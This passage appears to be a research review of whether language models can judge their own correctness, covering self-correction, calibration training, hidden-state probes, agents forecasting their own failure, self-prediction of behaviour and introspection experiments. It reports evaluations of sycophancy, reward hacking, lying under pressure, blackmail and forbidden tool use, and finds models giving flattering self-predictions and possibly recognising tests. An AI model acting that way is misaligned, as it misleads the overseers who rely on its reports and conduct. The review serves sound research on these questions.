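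The conversation in which a model reviews a patch may matter more than who wrote the patch. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were worse at telling their working patches from their faulty ones in the conversation where they had written them (AUROC 0.89 to 0.92) than in a fresh conversation (0.99). The study used the older SWE-bench tasks, so its AUROCs are not comparable with those for SWE-bench Pro. Kaddour's judges were separate agents, so they were overconfident even without the disadvantage of reviewing patches in the original conversation.

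### Whether models correct their own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the models of the time could correct their own answers without outside information about whether those answers were right. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

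Researchers had earlier reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the same procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

Whether a review helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

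change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a review fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 1.5, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, shows this pattern. It reports that self-correction by five non-reasoning models improved 233 answers and worsened 342, with less damage on harder questions. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that did not exist.

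These results leave open whether a model fails to correct an error because it cannot see it or because the error is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in different places. In one condition, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. The "blind spot" is the share of accuracy that the model loses when the error appears to be its own:

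blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For 14 open models without reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On school mathematics, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the user had made the error and 18% of the time when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in their own answer raised that to 80%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it.

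Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its own answers with reasoning off and 84% with it on. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, while examples made by reasoning models contain many such corrections. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

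Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, similarly found that models are often more likely to reject a wrong claim when it appears outside their own reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and told the model to check its work, then repeated the test with an identical copy of the claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 settings, the best placement significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning had little effect, so repetition alone does not explain the gain.

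Most of the reasoning models already rejected the claim often and gained less when it was moved. DeepSeek-R1 rejected it every time wherever it appeared, though in a very small test. Each of the main settings had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had not corrected the error without being told to check. Moving the claim mainly made the models more likely to point out the error. It changed the final answers little, since the models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong claim.

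Models may catch errors that researchers insert in their answers more easily than errors they make themselves. A model that can add correctly knows enough to reject an inserted false sum, but its own mistakes often come from something it does not know. When Tsui took real errors made by small models and attributed them to the user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Reasoning models have this difficulty too. In *RiddleBench* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ-32B identified flaws in its own reasoning in 17.3% of trials and flaws in another model's reasoning in 44.1%. Unlike in Tsui's experiment, the two sets of errors were different, so the model's own errors may have been harder to find. Any error left in a reasoning model's answer is one the model missed in whatever checking it did while writing.

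More reasoning does not necessarily remove such errors. Reasoning models often keep looking for other solutions after finding one, and *FoE* (2026) examined how they responded when a prompt pointed out an error. For errors in the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were real corrections. For errors in later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common than real corrections. Li (2026), as summarized in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, because their remaining errors are harder to correct.

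## Training models to predict their own failures

The tests of coding agents used models as released. The models' overconfidence could mean that they cannot estimate their own chances of success, or only that they had not been trained to.

### What ordinary reasoning training does

Developers often turn a language model into a reasoning model by first fine-tuning it on long worked solutions from a stronger model. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and declining to answer gets the same reward as a mistake.

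*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning models from each stage. The table gives the results for models with 32 billion parameters. The mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American competition, and the last column counts the questions the models declined in two factual sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | Factual questions declined |
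|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-following) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (worked solutions) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning added) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 63 |

In mathematics, both calibration and ranking were better at each stage. Skywork-32B solved fewer problems than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so greater accuracy cannot explain its better confidence estimates. On SimpleQA, however, the distilled model was worse calibrated than the instruction-following model, and Skywork-32B was only as well calibrated as the instruction-following model. Both reasoning models rarely declined a factual question. When they answered questions that the instruction-following model had declined, they were right less than 4% of the time.

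The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also declined fewer questions than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but its ECE on SimpleQA was lower (0.324 against 0.515). Yoon and colleagues likewise found better calibration in reasoning models on knowledge questions. In an earlier comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions, so reasoning training doesn't have to make a model less willing to say "I don't know". The distilled models may never have learned to decline, because they also started from base models without the instruction-following models' later training.

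### A network that reads the model's internal activity

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small added network, Gnosis, to judge its answers. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and uses two kinds of internal data. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, and attention maps record how strongly each token draws on the others. Gnosis works in four steps:

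1. While the model writes an answer, Gnosis collects the final layer's hidden states and the attention maps from every layer.
2. It compresses the hidden states to a fixed number of positions, for example 192, and each attention map to a fixed grid, for example 256 by 256. Its own computing cost therefore stays the same however long the answer is.
3. One part of the network summarizes the hidden states. Another summarizes the attention maps, including how concentrated the attention is and how far back it reaches.
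4. A final part combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They marked the answers automatically and trained only the added network on the results. The whole procedure cost about $25 for the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters.

These AUROCs are for answers by the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a reward model is a separate language model trained to score answers.

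| Method | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Small network reading only the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis had no academic questions in its training data, and its advantage over token entropy was smaller on them, ranging from 0.04 to 0.14 across four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the answers as text, outperformed Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87) and on the 20-billion-parameter model's mathematics answers (0.92 against 0.85). Ghasemabadi and Niu's claim that Gnosis consistently outperforms large judges is therefore too broad.

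These estimates are mostly made after an answer is finished, but Gnosis can also judge unfinished answers. With 40% of a mathematics answer, it performed as well as the reward model and the final-token network did with the whole answer. This could save computation on failing attempts, although a partial solution may already contain the mistake. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that solutions are wrong more often when they are long or written with low token confidence. Ghasemabadi and Niu's main comparisons include token confidence but not length.

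### Whether the model itself knows

If a small network can find signs of an error inside a model that states high confidence, the model's poor estimate of its own accuracy is not simply due to missing information. A company with access to the model's internals could use those signs immediately. But an added network can find a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes, and the model never receives Gnosis's estimate. Gnosis by itself therefore does not show that the model knows when it is wrong.

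Much of the information may also be available from outside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. In Ghasemabadi and Niu's tests, a Gnosis network trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored an AUROC of 0.93 on mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. The larger model's own Gnosis network scored 0.96, so most of the signal is not specific to one model.

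*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states for the question or another model's. Across all questions, probes that used the model's own hidden states generally did little or no better. The models matched in whether they were right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs of difficulty in one model also helped predict another's mistakes.

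The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. This suggests that models have a small amount of privileged information about their own factual memory, consistent with the six-point difference that Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK).

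### Teaching the model to state the internal estimate

Xi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to state a probe's confidence estimates. They trained the probe on the hidden state just before the final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions. They then replaced the confidence numbers in the reasoning model's answers with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited answers. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated 85% confidence. The researchers left York as the answer but changed the confidence to 66%.

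Training corrected much of Qwen3-14B's miscalibration on factual questions, reducing its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.542 to 0.113 on questions outside the training set. The trained model did not need a probe to state its confidence.

However, the probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

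Other researchers train stated confidence as part of reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidences written as text tend to collapse to a few values. Its method, CREDO, instead takes the confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens, and it improved accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a preparatory fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to use a wider range of confidences. This stage improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

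### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

An agent's estimates can have the same limitation. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls with text commands. After each action, the agent stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. The main agent used Qwen2.5-7B and solved the task in 20% of its attempts.

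Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five attempts at an easy task and one of five at a hard task. Throughout every attempt, it puts its chance of success at 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one. Its AUROC over all ten attempts is 0.8, but it cannot tell which attempts at either task will succeed.

Between-task AUROC measures how well an agent distinguishes tasks. It replaces each confidence with the agent's average for that task, and in this example it is also 0.8. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and is 0.5 here. Distinguishing tasks helps a user decide which ones to give to a person, while distinguishing attempts at the same task would help in deciding when to abandon one and start again.

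In the first three steps, the untrained 7B agent had a between-task AUROC of 0.825 and a within-task AUROC of 0.606. Only 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the within-task estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.515 to 0.696. A 14B agent ranked tasks about equally well (0.830), but its within-task AUROC was 0.456, not clearly different from guessing.

Episode length can make an agent seem better at predicting failure than it is. A successful attempt ends when the agent completes the task, but a failed one may continue to the 30-step limit. A formula could lower its confidence at every step without using any information about how the attempt is going. If one success ends after 10 steps and one failure lasts 30, this formula would give a randomly chosen step of the success a higher score than a randomly chosen step of the failure about 83% of the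 time.

Hathidara tested this formula on the 7B agent's attempts. Over all steps, its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. Within the same task, the figures were 0.750 and 0.651. In the first three steps, when most attempts are still running, the formula's AUROC fell to 0.499. Comparing confidences only at the same step of the same task also removes the effect of length, and the untrained agent's AUROC was then 0.633.

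### What training on outcomes changed

Hathidara then trained the 7B agent with reinforcement learning, using six attempts at each task. When an attempt ended, its outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) became the label for every step. Besides a reward for completing the task, each stated confidence c earned

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

E[r] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

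The average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability of success p. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by stating 0.2, 0.75 by stating 0.5 and 0.35 by stating 0.9, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Hathidara tested four variations of this reward and a control that rewarded task success and the correct format but not accurate confidence.

| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
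|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| AUROC across all attempts, first step | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Task success | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |

The large improvement in calibration came mostly from learning how often the agent fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer. Always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would have given a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

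The trained agents also learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner. With random variation turned off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence after its first action on every task, so it could rank tasks only after receiving some feedback. The trained agents could already rank them at the first step. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. But selecting the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave no better results than before training.

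Hathidara found no improvement after training in telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same ALFWorld task. Telling them apart may be partly impossible at the start of an attempt, since success also depends on actions the agent has not yet chosen. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because each before-and-after comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks and each version was trained only once.

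Results from TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, were more encouraging but unclear. In a paired comparison, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward caused the gain. The control agent's within-task AUROC was 0.517, similar to the trained agent's 0.506.

In a separate experiment on recorded ALFWorld attempts, the untrained agent's token entropy predicted the outcome better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.741 compared with 0.517. Token entropy still scored 0.707 after adjustment for step number and output length. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.681. In an online shopping simulation, six formulas for rewarding confidence gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.56. The choice of formula seems to matter much less than whether training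 rewards accurate confidence at all.

### Which failures give a warning

Token probabilities may also show how early in a model's reasoning a failure can be predicted. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) predicted wrong answers from the uncertainty of the tokens in a model's reasoning. They gave a simple classifier either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of the reasoning or all of it. They scored it by PR-AUC, which is high when a classifier finds most failures with few false alarms.

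They distinguish two patterns. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and continues confidently, so later tokens make the failure harder to detect. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and failure is easiest to predict from the full reasoning. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set as committed and the other 9 as persistent. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, showed the committed pattern on school mathematics and the persistent one on harder problems. The labels describe a model's results on a whole set of questions, so they do not show which pattern an individual failure followed.

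The reported 20 correct predictions out of 23 overstate the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure. Thoria and colleagues classified a combination as committed when an opening section predicted failure better than the full reasoning, so it is unsurprising that all 14 committed cases fit this prediction. They also chose the best of several opening sections, which favours the opening section over the full reasoning. Even so, its average advantage in PR-AUC was only 0.013.

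Self-consistency is a method that asks a model the same question several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign of correctness. If the model keeps using the same wrong approach, its answers will agree and the method will miss the error. The models that Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained had the same weakness.

Thoria and colleagues asked three models, one of which was a committed case, graduate-level science questions 15 times each. Agreement among the answers still predicted failure better than token uncertainty from one answer, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with about 0.42. Combining the two signals added between 0.026 and 0.045, but with only 198 questions, none of these gains was statistically significant.

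High token certainty can be a sign of failure rather than success. In Hathidara's recorded attempts, training made the agent's token probabilities much more concentrated. After that, failed attempts in TextWorld and the shopping simulation tended to have slightly lower entropy than successful ones (AUROC 0.40 and 0.43), so a monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of success would have done worse than chance.

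## Asking models to predict their own behaviour

The training experiments dealt with single answers and single attempts, but developers also want to know how a model tends to behave across many situations, including some that are too slow or expensive to test. The cheapest way to find out is to ask the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how useful the answers are by comparing 15 ways of predicting how 12 model entries would behave on nine evaluations. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and at a low setting.

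One evaluation measured accuracy on exam questions. The others measured behaviour such as giving way to a user's objections, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points (reward hacking), demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, and blackmail.

### One exam subject, from measurement to score

The test of giving way, known as sycophancy, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 exam subjects. For each subject, Blandfort and Pawar proceeded as follows:

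1. The model answers 20 questions, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.
2. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this situation and ask the model in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer.
3. They repeat both steps for the 23 test subjects and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

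A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores 0 because it doesn't show where the model gives way most. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and asked for a prediction on each, the correlation was +0.20. Using the other models' average measured rates as the prediction, without asking Llama anything, gave +0.37.

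Even a perfect predictor would not reach 1, because the measured rates contain chance variation. Suppose a model's true rates on two subjects are 25% and 35%. With 20 questions on each, the measured rates would come out in the wrong order about one time in five. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect:

ceiling = √reliability

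Reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same rates. Its square root is the ceiling on a method's score, so if reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a method that scores +0.24 has reached 30% of it. Combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5 were dropped.

### Taking "you" out of the question

A model might predict its own behaviour well using only general information about how AI assistants usually behave. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has privileged access to its own tendencies, its answers should match its behaviour more closely when the questions are about itself.

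| Who answered, and about whom | Information given | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
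| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Nobody (average of other models' measured behaviour) | None | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the question about "you" and the general question was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03).

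The +0.35 comes from averaging other models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors and makes self-prediction look worse than it is. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These scored +0.27 against that model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour.

A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself, so the control could still contain self-knowledge. Removing every "you" from the surrounding text made no difference to the comparison. However, the researchers also asked six models to predict a named model's exam accuracy from the exact questions. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model working on it, and the result affects its prediction whichever model the prediction is about. The general question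 is therefore not a pure test of knowledge about AI assistants.

Exam accuracy is the evaluation closest to predicting one's own failures. When the models had only a description, their predicted accuracy by subject had a correlation of +0.06 with their measured accuracy. When they had the exact questions, the correlation was +0.43. However, their answers to the general question had a correlation of +0.40, and the other models' measured accuracy had a correlation of +0.83. The models could partly judge which questions were hard, and these were mostly hard for every model, as Moran and Whiting also found.

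### A flattering bias

Models gave more favourable estimates when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, estimates for "you" were 15 percentage points lower when models were given a description and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. For exam accuracy, estimates from a description were 7 points higher for "you". Blandfort and Pawar planned this comparison only after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

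The bias was very strong on PropensityBench, which puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. All the models said they would not use the tool in any condition, and their predictions were 42 points too low on average.

The wording of the question may explain part of the bias. A model may answer "Would you?" with a statement of policy, but answer a question about AI agents in general with an estimate of frequency. In one comparison of the small models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% of the answers about a generic agent. So a model's assurance that it would not misbehave is weak evidence about what it will do.

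### Newer models and reasoning

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 better than the smaller models at predicting their own behaviour from a description. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

Reasoning improved GPT-5.5's self-predictions from the exact items by 0.06, but it improved the model's answers to the general question by 0.26. For DeepSeek, the gains were 0.19 and 0.28. Reasoning seems to have helped both models work through the items without giving them any special knowledge of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 did not improve on either question. Higher reasoning settings might have produced different results.

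In some agentic tests, the newer models also never misbehaved, so the tests could not show whether they can predict how their behaviour differs between conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the 24 conditions involving blackmail, leaks or a person's death, and a prediction of "never" would have been right. The models may have recognized that these were tests, but the experiment could not detect whether they had.

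### Where self-knowledge could have shown up

An evaluation can reveal self-knowledge only if models differ in a stable way. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy and 10% for reward hacking, so poor self-prediction on these two is weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

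The share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, but that evaluation had only seven test conditions. The model also saw only the opening state of a long conversation, so it had to predict the user's behaviour as well as its own.

Demographic bias is a better test because it involves single decisions, has 33 conditions and had a model-specific share of 76%. Self-prediction from a description scored −0.11. With the exact items, it scored +0.26, the same as the general question. The item-based predictions contained a little information that the other models' behaviour lacked, although this could have come from reading the items well.

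The researchers set 13 expectations before scoring the test data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed, including one about self-knowledge. In the earlier data, models had seemed to have some advantage in predicting their own exam accuracy and misuse of tools, but that advantage disappeared in the test data.

### Evidence that models predict themselves best

The evidence for privileged access is stronger for much smaller predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their response to a single hypothetical prompt. For example, a model read the start of a number sequence and had to say whether the number it would write next was even or odd. It had to answer immediately, without writing the number first.

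Before training on this task, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On new datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

One test for privileged access compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions, after both had trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. A shortage of training examples did not explain the gap.

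Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour, using no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions then followed its new behaviour. If it had relied on memorized facts about its old behaviour, it would have given the wrong answers, so this is good evidence that the model draws on its current internal processing.

The model probably predicts its behaviour by self-simulation, computing its response internally and then working out the property in question. Another model would compute a different response, which would explain the advantage. But Binder and colleagues could not get the method to work for long outputs such as stories, and the trained models did not improve on other tests of self-awareness.

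Models without special training have had mixed results in predicting their own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared 21 open models' answers about language with the probabilities the models assigned to text, and reported that the models failed to introspect.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion using Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that allow neither fine-tuning nor written reasoning. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its own answer. In another, it works out which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021), which the researchers interpret as privileged access. However, the other models were not equally informed, because they had not been trained on the behaviour of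 the model they were predicting. This makes Binder and colleagues' comparison more convincing.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first. These predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning, as measured by KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL divergence heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer of 95% for A has a divergence of 0.32, while an uninformed 50% has only 0.08. The predictions could therefore have scored better just by being less confident, without any foresight.

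### Training one prediction without the other

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models and tested whether it improved predictions of general behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting its behaviour on single prompts rose from 46% to 74%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34% to 70%. The two models barely improved at predicting, from a description, how often they would show a behaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual rates rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

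The researchers also trained models directly on their own rates of answering "yes" to groups of questions. This improved the models' predictions for new groups of the same kind and, somewhat, their predictions of demographic bias. It did not consistently improve their predictions of exam accuracy or sycophancy.

This training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model may describe how it behaved before training. This happened with Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B's predictions matched its new behaviour better (0.93, compared with 0.74 for the old).

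### Injecting a concept into a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether a model could detect changes to its hidden states. He recorded the hidden states for a prompt containing a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

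At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can diagnose a mistake. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from before that word, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

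Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails, that injection is an unnatural situation, and that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialized.

### What the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable trials and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

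The models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 14% correct for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. They still count this as introspection.

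Some of the detections probably came from a tendency to answer "yes". At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. The detection rate for injected thoughts was higher than the rate of these false claims, so the tendency does not explain the whole effect.

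In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injected thought from an unusual prompt. In some trials they left the hidden states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and still favoured injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

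The models may therefore respond to anything irregular. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not claim that models cannot introspect.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so success on this task does not require privileged access to those states.

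Their second, stricter condition for introspection is that the report must come from a representation of the internal state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold could be accurate without meeting this condition. Binder and colleagues' results don't meet it either, since a model can simulate its response without representing anything about its own processing. But a simple threshold alarm would still be useful for predicting failures if it were reliable.

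A disturbance can also be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. With the most favourable settings, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answered correctly 89.6% of the time. A simple classifier using the hidden states reached 99.1%, and even on an untrained network it scored 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A model could therefore locate a disturbance without any wider ability to inspect its own processing.

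### Noticing a disturbance and knowing a failure rate

The two sides' findings are compatible because their tests depend on different information. An injected concept and the model's likely response to a short prompt are both present in the computation that produces the report. But if a model abandons 30% of its correct answers to legal questions, nothing in its processing of a single question has to represent that rate. To calculate this failure rate, the model would need a record of its results or a way to simulate many cases and combine them.

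Blandfort and Pawar propose this explanation as a hypothesis. It fits their finding that training improved predictions about single prompts but not about rates. It also fits the small model-specific signals that Kadavath et al. and Ashuach et al. found for factual questions, since whether a model can recall a particular fact may be apparent while it processes the question.

However, models can sometimes report a general tendency. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise mattered compared with its price. The training data never stated these preferences, only the resulting choices.

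After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By step 3,000 the correlation had risen to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report preferences. Choosing and reporting also relied on more similar internal components in models that reported accurately than in models that did not (0.34 against 0.08, where the maximum similarity is 1).

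These preferences affect every choice the model makes for a character, so it must represent them in some form that a report could use. But a model can answer a question without representing its own failure rate. So although Atkinson and colleagues' result shows that models can come to report some dispositions, it is not evidence that they can come to report their failure rates.

As a direct test, Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its hidden states while it answers. If the classifier succeeded where the model's own predictions failed, the hidden states would contain the information and the model would be failing to report it.

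## Whether models report the failures they notice

When an agent's report on a finished task leaves out something that went wrong, the agent either did not notice the problem, which is a failure of diagnosis, or noticed it and did not report it, which is a failure of reporting.

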